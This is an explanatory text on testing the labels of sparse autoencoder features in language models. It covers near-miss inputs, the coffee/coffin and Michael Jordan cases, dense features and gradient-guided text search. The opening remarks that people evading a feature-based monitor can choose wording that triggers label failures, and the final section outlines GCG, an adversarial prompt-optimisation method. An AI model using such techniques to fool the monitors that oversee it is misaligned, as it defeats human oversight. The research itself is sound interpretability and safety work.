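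A failure that is rare in one collection of text may be common in another. "Coffin" seldom appears in general web text, but an undertaker's website may have it on every page. If a company uses a feature to monitor a model, people who want to evade the monitor can choose wording that causes the failure.

A concept and its usual words nearly always occur together, and a larger random sample would not solve this problem. A feature that detects the topic of coffee would fire on many of the same passages as one that detects the word "coffee", so ordinary text gives little reason to prefer one label to the other. To tell them apart, a tester has to write text that discusses coffee without using the word, or that uses the word while discussing something else.

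### Writing the inputs

The tester first lists rival labels that fit the top examples equally well. For each rival, the tester writes an input for which the rival and the original label imply different activations, and a control that differs from that input in as few words as possible. Kissane and colleagues' sentence about fingernails on "a chalk" was such an input because it made "board" the likely next word without the repetition that their label required.

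In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used short phrases to test features of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. One feature has the label "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance". It fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", which rules out the rival label "African places". Another feature fit its label, "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", much less well. It fired on whatever followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone.

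The tester also has to check how the model divides words into tokens. Llama's vocabulary has a single token for "coffee", while "coffin" begins with the token "coff". Two words that look alike may therefore share no tokens, and a feature that responds to one token can fail to respond to the same letters inside a longer token.

Many labels are too vague to contradict until someone decides what they cover. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 percent of GPT-4's neuron descriptions. A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. A tester who decides this only after seeing the activations can make almost any result fit the label.

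*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, ranks the evidence for a label by how hard the test was. Selected activating examples are weak evidence, and correct predictions on new positive and negative examples are moderate. Stronger evidence comes from difficult negatives and counterexamples, and from showing that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The controls also have to suit the label. For example, a feature for a grammatical pattern should keep firing when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not.

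### Kinds of near miss

A near miss is an input that resembles the labelled concept in wording or topic but does not contain it. The table gives an example of each common kind. It also includes a paraphrase, which does contain the concept and so should make the feature fire.

| Kind of input | Label under test | Example | Should the feature fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spelling, another meaning | Outer space | "The space between his teeth" | No |
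| Shared word piece | References to coffee | "They lowered the coffin" | No |
| Same topic without the concept | References to coffee | "The shop sells tea and pastries" | No |
| Concept described without its usual words | References to coffee | "The dark, bitter drink kept the night shift awake" | Yes |
| Concept mentioned but not instantiated | Expressions of regret | "The lecture compared how languages express regret" | No |

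Including a paraphrase of the concept in the same test helps to explain a false firing. If a feature labeled "coffee" fires on "coffin" but not on "the dark, bitter drink", it probably responds to part of a word. The distinction between mentioning a concept and instantiating it matters for labels that name something a text does, such as expressing regret, lying or containing a bug, because a text can discuss any of these without doing it. A tester can also insert a concept's typical words into unrelated text to see whether the words alone make the feature fire.

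Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested SAEs on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word with several meanings, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each pair, they checked whether the same SAE feature activated most strongly on the shared word in both sentences.

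In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, SAEs separated different meanings of a word more often from about the sixth layer onwards. By then, the model has had more chances to add information from the surrounding words. A feature from an early layer is therefore more likely to fail when a word is used with another meaning, and the failure may reflect what the model has computed by that layer.

An SAE that activated features at random would also give different top features for different meanings, so this result needs some care. A good SAE must also keep the same top feature when the meaning stays the same. Minegishi and colleagues also acknowledge that the most active feature on a word may have nothing to do with its meaning. Their test compares whole SAEs and does not check any particular label.

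### Error rates for confident descriptions

Huang and colleagues had already tested neuron descriptions systematically in this way. They randomly sampled 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawing from the roughly 1,700 (the top 0.6 percent) that scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's own evaluation.

For each description, they built two sets of test sentences. To find misses, they had GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each one. To find false firings, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. For descriptions about spelling, they used a program instead, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters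 in a token.

On average, the neurons had a sensitivity of 64 percent and a specificity of 50 percent. The descriptions still carried information, since their F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons.

OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help identify the best of these descriptions. All 300 descriptions scored between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would weaken any correlation. Still, someone who trusted every description above 0.8 would have relied on many that were wrong half the time.

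Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, had a sensitivity of 78 percent, compared with 62 percent for the others.

Some of the false firings were on text that meant the opposite of the description. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers took sentences that fit this description and replaced each adjective with its opposite, so that "a minor turning point" became "a major turning point". The neuron's activations had a similar distribution on both sets. The researchers inspected 100 descriptions by hand and found at least six errors of this type.

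In another case, the errors suggested a better description. A neuron described as "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it missed days that did not follow "on", so the preposition apparently mattered as much as the day. More often, the inputs that unexpectedly activated a neuron had no clear relation to its description but did form a coherent group, as expected of a neuron that represents several concepts.

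The search for false firings used existing text, so it could still miss rare ones. Only the sentences with opposites were strictly near misses. Later researchers have used language models to write near misses in bulk. The study tested neurons rather than SAE features, which are less often polysemantic and should do better on such tests.

### Coffee, coffins and Morocco

Ronge and colleagues wanted to know whether Templeton and colleagues' results for Claude 3 Sonnet would hold for a model that anyone can examine. They used Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of SAEs from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which were trained on all 32 layers of the model. The version they chose has 32,768 features per layer. The labels came from OpenAI's o4-mini. They identify each feature by its layer and number, so 18/9463 is feature 9463 in layer 18.

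That feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was the example that worked. It fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, but missed a few in the English passage, including "ristretto" and "crema". The researchers then wrote four sentences for each level of Templeton and colleagues' relevance scale, from one about vacuum energy at level 0 to one about a cappuccino in a coffeehouse at level 3. The feature's average and maximum activations both rose with each level.

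Ronge and colleagues reversed the original check by choosing the text first and then measuring the activation. Their check could find only errors that its 16 sentences could trigger, and none of the sentences contained an unrelated word that looks like "coffee". In a separate set of short inputs, the feature that passed this check also fired on part of "Covfefe" and part of a nonsense string containing "coffee", so it responds to some word pieces.

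Feature 29/30028, labelled "references to coffee", did worse. It fired on "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it fires on other references to coffee. The main text says it also fires on "coffee" and related terms, but an appendix shows it not firing anywhere in a paragraph about espresso and explains that "coffee" has its own token. If the appendix is right, the feature fires wrongly on "coffin" and also misses most references to coffee.

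The researchers tested the feature's effect on the model's output by suppressing it with a steering coefficient of −20 and giving the model a sentence about a funeral that stopped at "five people lowered the". The unmodified model continued with "coffin into the grave", and the steered model with "casket into the ground". The word "coffin" disappeared but the meaning stayed almost the same, which suggests that the feature affects the use of a particular word more than the topic. This is only modest evidence, because it is one pair of continuations and "casket" is a natural word in that position.

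A tester who only amplified the feature could easily have concluded that the label was right. With a steering coefficient of 10, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" and a fluent passage about it, where the unmodified model had chosen a margarita.

Two other labels failed in similar ways:

- **18/6893, "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts"**, also fired on the piece "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals". Amplifying it changed the model's answer to a question about a North African country from Algeria to Morocco. On the prompt "My day starts", a stronger push produced a passage that repeated the word "morning" and never mentioned Morocco.
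- **18/14711, "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences"**, fired on "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. When the researchers suppressed it, a passage about photography replaced "exposure" with "way a picture looks".

Ronge and colleagues suggest that such failures may occur because the feature combines several concepts, the label is wrong, or the steering failed. A near miss alone does not show which of these happened, and distinguishing a wrong label from a mixed feature requires further tests.

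### Labels that held up, and labels that overlap

The paper also presents three more abstract labels as successes: regret and sadness, hypothetical statements, and lists. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the activation tests did not include near misses. The test paragraph for "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" (17/16706) was sad but also full of words such as "grief" and "sorrow", so a feature that responded only to those words would have passed too.

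Steering gives some support for the broader label. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model completed "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight", which is sad but uses none of the obvious words for sadness.

The same question applies to the hypothetical-statement feature (19/12491). The test paragraph imagined a different past in several ways, including with "suppose" and "what if". The researchers describe the feature as firing on "have" after words like "could" and "would", so a label for that construction may be more accurate than one for hypothetical situations in general. For the list feature (16/24361), amplification turned a definition of photosynthesis into a lettered list of pigments, which fits the feature's label.

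Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. For each label, they chose ten words or phrases that should fit it better than the other four labels, such as "Latte art" for the label about café culture. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets.

The test inputs may explain part of this failure. One of the five is the drinks feature, which fires after "cup of" or "drank", and isolated words such as "Merlot" and "Espresso" don't provide that context. A feature that depends on context needs test sentences that supply several contexts. Otherwise, the result will be hard to interpret if the feature doesn't fire.

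More than 150 features across all layers have labels that mention coffee. Three of them, including the one that fires on coffins, share the label "references to coffee", but their activations and steering effects differ. Another, in layer 1, is labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". The labelling model could evidently detect the shared spelling when its examples contained both words.

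Ronge and colleagues conclude from cases like these that safety work should focus less on what a feature represents and more on what happens when someone changes it. Their steering results show that this is difficult too. A tennis feature (16/12285) changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature about the health effects of coffee (15/4922) produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, tea at 6 and broken text at 8. Amplifying a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" (18/16371) changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin.

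### Features that fire almost everywhere

Some labels can be contradicted with almost any sentence, not just a carefully written one. Ronge and colleagues found features that fire on more than 90 percent of all tokens. One of them (15/3179) is labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" but fires on almost 97 percent of tokens.

The label is clearly wrong, but the feature may still carry information. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of these features from the model's vectors and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer features that fired this often, so such features seem to come from the language model rather than from SAE training.

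Sun and colleagues found that some of these features track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and that others affect how uncertain the model is about the next token. A third group of features seems to follow the main subject of a text, whatever it is. One pair followed casinos and a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another.

They tested this by steering the model towards one member of such a pair and using a language model to judge which member the output resembled. For this pair, the judge rated about 4 percent of cases unclear with examples from the same text, and 71 percent with examples from other texts. A labeller who saw only passages about one subject could therefore give such a feature a confident label that fails everywhere else. That might explain the climate label, but nobody has shown that the Llama feature belongs to this group.

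Ronge and colleagues also found features that respond far more strongly to the special token that opens every text than to any ordinary word. One feature, labelled "monetary values and financial information" (20/6246), had an activation of 156 on this token. Ronge's team expected some response because the token appears in all the texts used for training and labelling. But He and colleagues excluded its vectors when they trained the SAEs, so the SAEs never learned to reconstruct them.

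*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* suggests why the response is so large. In Llama 3.1 8B, extreme values are concentrated at the first token. At the middle layer, a single direction accounts for 97 percent of the variance in the model's vectors, but only 3 percent when the first token is excluded. If an encoder's weights point even slightly along that direction, the dot product at the first token can be very large. This is a likely explanation for the peaks, although the paper's results come from SAEs trained for that study and do not cover the features that Ronge and colleagues list.

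The rest of a feature's activations can still be meaningful despite these peaks. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the financial feature, the model's text about an interest-rate meeting lost its percentages and figures, roughly as expected from the feature's label. A tester should leave out the opening token, because otherwise the highest activation in every sentence may come from a token with no content.

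### What the failures count against

Ronge and colleagues' study does not give a failure rate. They chose their cases by hand and say they lacked the resources to be exhaustive or representative. They used one model, one set of SAEs and one labelling method. The SAEs were also small, each with roughly a thousandth as many features as Templeton and colleagues' largest. A larger SAE might have separate features for coffee and "coff", but there would also be many more labels to check.

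The researchers argue that even a few easily found failures are cause for concern in safety-critical uses. This is a reasonable argument against trusting a label without testing it, but it does not show how often a typical label fails.

The features themselves may still be good even if their labels are wrong. A feature that fires on "coff" in every context could be consistent, and "the word piece 'coff'" would be a short, accurate label for it. Under that label, firing on "coffin" is correct. Language models have to read and produce word pieces, so an SAE that reconstructs their vectors well should find features for some of those pieces.

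Ronge and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the aim was to find features akin to human concepts and that features for character sequences undermine it. Both sides have a point, because they are assessing different claims. Features for character sequences count against the claim that SAEs recover the concepts people care about, but not against the weaker claim that people can understand what SAE features respond to. The distinction makes little immediate difference to someone who relies on the original label, because a search for text about coffee would still return text about funerals.

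## A sports-figure feature that fires on something else

When a feature fires on text its label doesn't cover, as one coffee feature did on "coffin", the mismatch can have several causes, each needing a different correction. Athletes are good examples for telling these causes apart because they share names with other people and places and have close ties to teams, sponsors and rivals.

Nobody seems to have published a full investigation of an SAE feature that is labeled with an athlete's name but also fires on unrelated text. The Michael Jordan feature discussed below is therefore an invented example, with no activation values. Public records of similar features and published studies of neurons suggest what such an investigation might find.

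### Athletes' names in published work

The closest published case concerns neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) collected passages that name athletes from five sports and cut each one off after the name. They then looked in Pythia, a family of open language models, for single neurons whose activation on the surname separated the athletes of one sport from those of the other four.

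They found such neurons, but the neurons responded to more than the names. The researchers calculated each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary and found that most of the neurons responded to anything about their sport, but the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Many hockey players are Canadian, so a neuron for Canada can pick them out from other athletes without responding to hockey. The original comparison could not reveal this because it included no Canadians who weren't athletes.

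Gurnee and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a neuron that seems to respond to politicians. Comparing politicians only with other people doesn't rule out that the neuron responds to anything political, and comparing them only with random words doesn't rule out that it responds to any person.

There is less evidence from SAEs. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) mentions a football feature in an SAE for images, and some of that feature's example pictures have nothing to do with football.

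### What the public records show

Neuronpedia has two labels for feature 4871 of an SAE at the input to GPT-2 Small (0-res-jb/4871). GPT-3.5 wrote "phrases or terms related to basketball player LeBron James", and GPT-4o mini wrote "mentions of LeBron James and Kobe Bryant". Firing on "Kobe" would contradict a strict reading of the first label but fit the second. Neuronpedia has a broader label, "names of notable athletes, particularly in basketball and football", for a feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Firing on a tennis player's name would fit this label, since "particularly" doesn't exclude other sports.

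The records also list the tokens that a feature's direction would make most likely if the model applied it straight to its output. For feature 4871, the list starts with "LeBron" and "Kobe", followed by "Kanye" and "Messi", then the basketball players Durant and Westbrook. The high ranking of a rapper and a footballer suggests another possible label, such as celebrities whom people often call by one name. But the list comes from the decoder, and the encoder determines when the feature fires, so the list can only suggest inputs to try. Some lists aren't useful even for that. For a feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the label "LeBron", Neuronpedia lists "Durant" first with a score of 0.07 and "charcoal" next with 0.06.

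Feature 4871 fired on about 1,100 tokens, or 0.035 percent of a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. The SAE reads the model's vectors before the first layer, when each vector contains only the token and its position in the text. The feature therefore has the same activation on "James" in "LeBron James" as in "Henry James" if the word is at the same position. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a researcher could calculate the feature's activation for every token at all 128 positions, about 6.4 million combinations, and know exactly what it responds to in passages of that length.

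This isn't possible deeper in the model. Neuronpedia has another LeBron James feature, from an SAE five layers later (5-res-jb/8613), which fired on 0.014 percent of tokens, less than half as often as the earlier feature. By that layer, the model has added information from earlier words to each vector, so the feature could respond to the person instead of the token. There are far too many possible contexts to check, so the tester has to choose among them.

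### A test set for "Michael Jordan"

Suppose that a feature from the middle layers of a language model has the label "the basketball player Michael Jordan". A test set might include these inputs:

| Kind of input | Example | Should the feature fire? |
|---|---|---|
| The bare name | "Michael Jordan" | Yes |
| The surname in another use | "Syria, Lebanon and Jordan signed the agreement" | No |
| A namesake | "The Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan" | No |
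| A team-mate | "Scottie Pippen brought the ball up the court" | No |
| A rival | "Isiah Thomas led Detroit to the title" | No |
| A sponsor | "Nike sold more running shoes" | No |
| Another sport | "Serena Williams won in straight sets" | No |
| A biography without the name | "The Chicago guard who left basketball for minor-league baseball" | Yes |
| The name in another script | "Майкл Джордан" | Yes |
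| Unrelated text | "Beat two eggs and add the flour" | No |

Word order matters because these models process text from left to right. In "Jordan signed the agreement with Syria", nothing before "Jordan" points to the Middle East, so a firing there could be a reasonable guess. In the table's example, Syria and Lebanon come before "Jordan". For the biography, the tester should look for a firing near the end, since the early words could describe many players.

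The tester has to decide in advance how to classify mentions of Nike's Air Jordan shoes, which are a borderline case. Each row also needs several sentences, so that one odd sentence doesn't decide the result.

Gurnee and colleagues' work on compound words shows why a test set needs many inputs like the egg recipe, as well as near misses. They searched for neurons that fire on a phrase such as "prime factors" but not on other phrases containing one of its words. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

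Stanford NLP has a page of ranked passages for a concept labelled as names and categories related to "sports figures, entertainment personnel, and notable events". The top nine passages all mention Michael Jordan, LeBron James or Tom Brady, but they also all draw a comparison or lead into one. For instance, one likens single-cell sequencing to the way LeBron James analyses moves on the court. Plain sports facts, such as Lionel Messi winning the Golden Shoe, rank lower. The label might therefore need to mention analogies. To find out, a tester could add rows for a match report about Jordan with no comparison in it and an analogy that mentions no celebrity.

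### Five explanations for one firing

Suppose the constructed feature passes most of these tests but also fires on "Jordan" in "Syria, Lebanon and Jordan signed the agreement". At least five explanations are possible, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation | Prediction | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| The label is too narrow | The feature fires on other members of a wider category, such as famous names | Replace "Jordan" with other members of that category |
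| The feature follows a word piece | It fires on "Jordan" in any sentence but not on a description of the player | Keep "Jordan" and change the words before it |
| The feature mixes two concepts | It fires on basketball and on the Middle East even where the word "Jordan" is absent | Sort its firings into groups by meaning |
| The model links the two | Other features for the player fire on the same word, and sport in the text strengthens them | Add or remove sport, and check the other features |
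| The firing is weak interference | Its activation is low, and other firings of similar strength have little in common | Read a sample at that strength, then try a second SAE |

Minimal edits are the easiest place to start. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Trenton Bricken, first author on *Towards Monosemanticity*, suggested automating them by having one model edit the text, predict whether the feature will fire, and search for what makes the difference.

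To test whether the feature follows the token "Jordan" rather than the player, the tester can put the word after "the River", "the singer" and "a bag of". If the feature fires each time but doesn't fire on the biography or the Russian name, it probably follows the token. Neuronpedia has what seems to be such a feature in Gemma 2 2B. Its label is "mentions of the name 'Jordan'", and its direction promotes "JORDAN", "Jord", "ORDAN" and "Jordanian". The Russian test is only informative if the model understands the name in that script, so the tester should first check that the model can continue a Russian sentence about Jordan's career.

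Replacing "Jordan" with "Egypt" or "Madonna" tests whether the label is too narrow and the feature responds to a wider class of names. One plausible class is names that the model knows something about. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified features in Gemma 2 2B that fire differently on known and unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs. Someone who saw such a feature fire only on famous players could easily label it "basketball stars". To rule this out, a tester needs to try famous names from outside sport and the names of obscure players.

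If the right category is only slightly wider than the label, the feature should fire less often on inputs that are less similar to what the label describes. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) measured this for an SAE feature that fires mainly on pictures of gulls. It also fired on 53 percent of pictures of horned puffins, 40 percent of white pelicans, 17 percent of brown pelicans and 10 percent of red-breasted mergansers, but on almost no pictures of warblers or hummingbirds. The right label for it is therefore broader than "gulls" but much narrower than "birds".

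Labels for the same unit can differ widely in scope. In *NeuronScope* (2026), the descriptions of what appears to be one neuron range from the token "Rolla", a town in Missouri, to the name of any town in the world. Testing the neuron on a few place names from other countries would distinguish between these two descriptions.

If the feature responds to basketball and the Middle East separately, it should fire on "Pippen" and on "Syria" even without the word "Jordan". Sorting its firings into groups would help reveal this. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) does this for neurons by multiplying each entry of the input vector by the neuron's weight for that entry. The sum of these products, plus any bias, determines the neuron's activation, so inputs with similar lists of products activate the neuron for similar reasons. Grouping the lists can show that two inputs produce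 equal activations for different reasons. The same calculation is possible with an SAE feature's encoder weights.

A feature that fires on two groups of inputs doesn't necessarily represent two concepts. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish a neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons, which have a shared meaning, from one that fires on dice and poetry, which don't, but they admit that the distinction is subjective. For example, *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) includes a neuron that responds to "ESPN" and "championship" as well as "drama" and "blockbuster". The accompanying explanation describes this as a blend of sports and entertainment, but someone else might see a single concept, popular entertainment.

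A larger SAE doesn't settle the question either. If it had one feature for the player and another for the country, that could be because the smaller SAE had too few features to separate them. But a single broad concept can also split into several features in a larger SAE. Bricken gave the example of a small SAE with one feature for birds and a larger one with features for different types of bird.

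The language model may retrieve facts about the player whenever it reads "Jordan", even when the text is about the country. Links between a name and related facts are a normal part of how models recall facts. In a second Dwarkesh Podcast interview, in 2025, Bricken described how researchers can see a model go from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" when asked about his sport. Models also store links between people. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a neuron in CLIP, OpenAI's model for images and text, that responds to Donald Trump and more weakly to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

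If the model makes this link, other features related to the player, such as one for the Chicago Bulls, should also fire on "Jordan" in the sentence about Syria. Changing the agreement to one about a basketball tournament should raise their activations, but a feature that follows the token should stay about as active as before.

The tester could also remove the feature by subtracting its contribution, $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$, from the model's vector at "Jordan", and see how the probabilities of later words change. If words about the country become less likely, the feature was probably carrying some of the model's information about the country, which an association with the player would not explain. A drop in the probability of basketball words would not distinguish the two explanations, because the feature's direction may promote those words regardless of why it fired.

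The link may still exist even if nothing changes. Gurnee and colleagues removed single neurons that track facts about people, such as their occupation, and found very little effect on the model's answers. They suggest the model had worked out the fact earlier or stored it in several places.

Steering is even less decisive here. Steering the Jordan feature might fill the output with basketball, but this wouldn't explain why the feature fired on the name of a country. When experimenters pushed Gemma 2 2B along its known-entity feature direction, by about twice the length of the model's own vector, the model invented facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the known-entity feature to separate the effects of steering from what the model does on its own.

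Interference usually produces low activations, so a firing on the country at close to the feature's maximum would be evidence against interference. A weak firing is harder to interpret, because a feature that represents both concepts can also respond more weakly to one of them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined GPT-2 neurons that respond to several concepts and found that the activations for different concepts mostly had different averages and limited overlap. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP, notes that what a neuron responds to sometimes changes abruptly between medium and strong activations.

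The tester should therefore read a random sample of other firings at about the same strength. If many are about the Middle East, the feature probably has a second concept with a lower typical activation. If they range across topics such as cooking, tax law and football, interference is more likely.

A second SAE trained on the same layer of the same model can then help locate the cause. If its Michael Jordan feature doesn't fire on the country, the cause is probably in the first SAE. If both features fire, the cause is more likely to be in the language model, and could be a real link or interference among the model's own directions.

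This comparison requires two features that match. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) paired features from two SAEs and had a GPT model score how well their explanations agreed. One pair, about future events with specific timeframes, scored 10 out of 10. Another scored 2 because one feature responded to mathematical markup and the other to the start of code blocks in Go and Rust. Before comparing the unexpected firing, the tester should check that both Jordan features fire on the same ordinary sentences about him.

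### What one counterexample refutes

Read strictly, the label "the basketball player Michael Jordan" means that the feature fires only on references to him. Even one weak activation on the country Jordan refutes this. Limiting the label to activations above some cutoff makes it a new claim, which needs a test on new inputs.

The tester must first check that the counterexample is real. The tester can easily repeat the run, because the same text gives the same activations. A more likely mistake is misreading the input, perhaps by missing a mention of the player a few sentences earlier.

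A single counterexample isn't enough to estimate how often the label is wrong. Feature 4871 fired 1,100 times in a sample. If one of those firings was wrong, its specificity would be 99.9 percent, and if 550 were wrong, it would be 50 percent. A tester could find the same sentence about Syria in either case. The test set can't be used to estimate the rate either, because the tester chose the inputs for their difficulty. If the feature fires wrongly on three of the seven kinds of input that shouldn't activate it, it doesn't follow that 43 percent of its firings in ordinary text are wrong.

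A test set can also make a label look much better than it is. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. But fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score much.

A feature with a refuted label can still be useful for some tasks. Its firings can be good evidence for a rare concept even if many of them are wrong, as with the weak firings of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature. They would help someone looking for passages about Jordan, but a system that automatically acted on every firing would make many mistakes.

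A feature's exact label may matter little for broader tasks. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a feature for sports statistics in a model that sorts news articles by topic. The researchers grouped articles by how strongly they activated the feature, and the model gave the sports category a high probability in every group. Even if a few of the weaker activations were on attendance figures instead of match statistics, the feature would still predict the model's classification well.

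A stronger objection to using such a feature is that other methods may do the job better. An ordinary text search finds "Michael Jordan" without an SAE. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) cites two large evaluations in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines at detecting concepts or steering models, and argues that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. For that purpose, a label only has to suggest something worth investigating, and an unexpected firing may be more valuable than an expected one. For example, Gurnee and colleagues' hockey neuron became more interesting when it turned out to respond to Canada.

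A label revised after a counterexample should be tested on inputs that were not used to write it. The label "Michael Jordan, or Jordan in a list of countries" fits every firing so far, but it would fit them just as well if the feature responded to the word "Jordan" everywhere. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose earlier label was "third-person singular verbs". Sentences written to fit this label failed to activate the feature, and the paper identifies the actual trigger as the word "Hates" in film titles. The new label is easy to test further, using "Hates" outside a title and film titles that contain other verbs.

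## Searching automatically for inputs that make a feature fire

Every row of the Michael Jordan test set came from someone's guess about what besides the player might make the feature fire. A feature can also fire on inputs nobody would think to try, such as a misspelling or a scrap of code. To find such inputs, researchers use a program that changes a text step by step and keeps the changes that raise the feature's activation.

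### Stating the problem

Let $f_i(x)$ be the activation of feature $i$ on a text $x$, measured at a chosen token. The basic problem, called activation maximisation, is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_i(x)$$

Finding the text that activates a feature most strongly does not test the feature's specificity. If a feature labelled "coffee" tracks coffee, that text will probably mention coffee, which supports the label. The text is also likely to be gibberish, because most sequences of tokens are. Researchers therefore add a condition to the search.

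They can start from a text $x_0$ that does not contain the concept and limit the number of changes:

$$\max_x f_i(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $d$ is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. With ε = 1, the program may change at most one token.

Alternatively, they can subtract a penalty for unnatural text:

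$$\max_x \; f_i(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\ln p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

The average in the penalty is the text's cross-entropy, which is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict from the ones before it. The cross-entropy would be about 3 if every token had a probability of 1 in 20, and about 9 if every token had a probability of 1 in 8,000. The constant λ sets how much activation the search gives up for more natural text.

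### Images came first

Researchers first used activation maximisation on image networks, where they call it feature visualisation. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* describes a unit that seems to respond to clouds against a blue sky, judging by the photographs that activate it most. An image optimised for the unit shows that it responds to fluffy things in general, including ropes. The program has to favour smooth images to produce a recognisable picture. If it instead has to keep the image close to a starting photograph, it produces an adversarial example, which can look unchanged to a person even though the network responds very differently.

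People learn little about a network from ordinary adversarial examples, because the changes look like noise. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made the changes easier to describe by optimising the internal values of an image generator instead of individual pixels. In one experiment, they searched for patches that would make an image classifier mistake bees for flies. The patches contained coloured balls, which suggested that the classifier associates a bee next to colourful balls with the label "fly".

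They then tested this guess with natural images. When they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the classifier's answer changed from "bee" with 55 percent confidence to "fly" with 97 percent. The traffic light came from an ordinary photograph, so the mistake did not depend on an invisible pattern in the optimised patch.

Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects for most associations they tested, and showed the six most affected of 50 source images. Their results show that people can use the associations to cause mistakes, but not how common those mistakes are. They also studied the classifier's final answer, not a feature inside it. But the same steps work for features: searching for an input, guessing why it works, and testing the guess on inputs that did not come from the search.

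### Ranking token swaps with gradients

A program can search for an image by making a pixel slightly redder, checking whether the activation rises, and continuing in that direction. It can't change text this gradually, because there is no token halfway between "coffee" and "tea". It could instead adjust the vectors that represent the tokens and then pick the nearest real tokens, but in early attempts the last step often lost most of the activation. Trying every text is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ texts of 12 tokens.

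Most current methods use gradients to decide which swaps are worth trying. Suppose the token at some position is $a$, with the vector $\mathbf{w}_a$, and let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the activation with respect to that vector. Each entry of $\mathbf{g}$ gives the rate at which the activation rises as the matching entry of the vector increases. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the vector by $\mathbf{w}_b - \mathbf{w}_a$, so the estimated effect is

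$$f_i(\text{with } b) - f_i(\text{with } a) \approx \mathbf{g} \cdot (\mathbf{w}_b - \mathbf{w}_a)$$

For example, if $\mathbf{w}_a$ = (1, 0) and $\mathbf{g}$ = (0.5, 2), a token at (0, 1) has an estimated effect of −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 and a token at (3, 0) has one of 1, so the program would rank the first token higher. A single backward pass through the model gives $\mathbf{g}$ at every position, which is enough to rank every possible swap.

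The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from one token to the other, which it rarely does. The program therefore has to check the promising swaps by running them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and others published in 2023 as a way to change a chat model's output, repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the gradient at every position in the current text.
2. List the few hundred highest-ranked tokens for each position.
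3. Make a batch of new texts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from these lists.
4. Run the model on all of them and keep the best.

When a feature does not fire, the ReLU sets its activation to zero, so the gradient is also zero and can't guide the search. The program can instead use the encoder's output before the ReLU, which still shows how far the feature is from firing.

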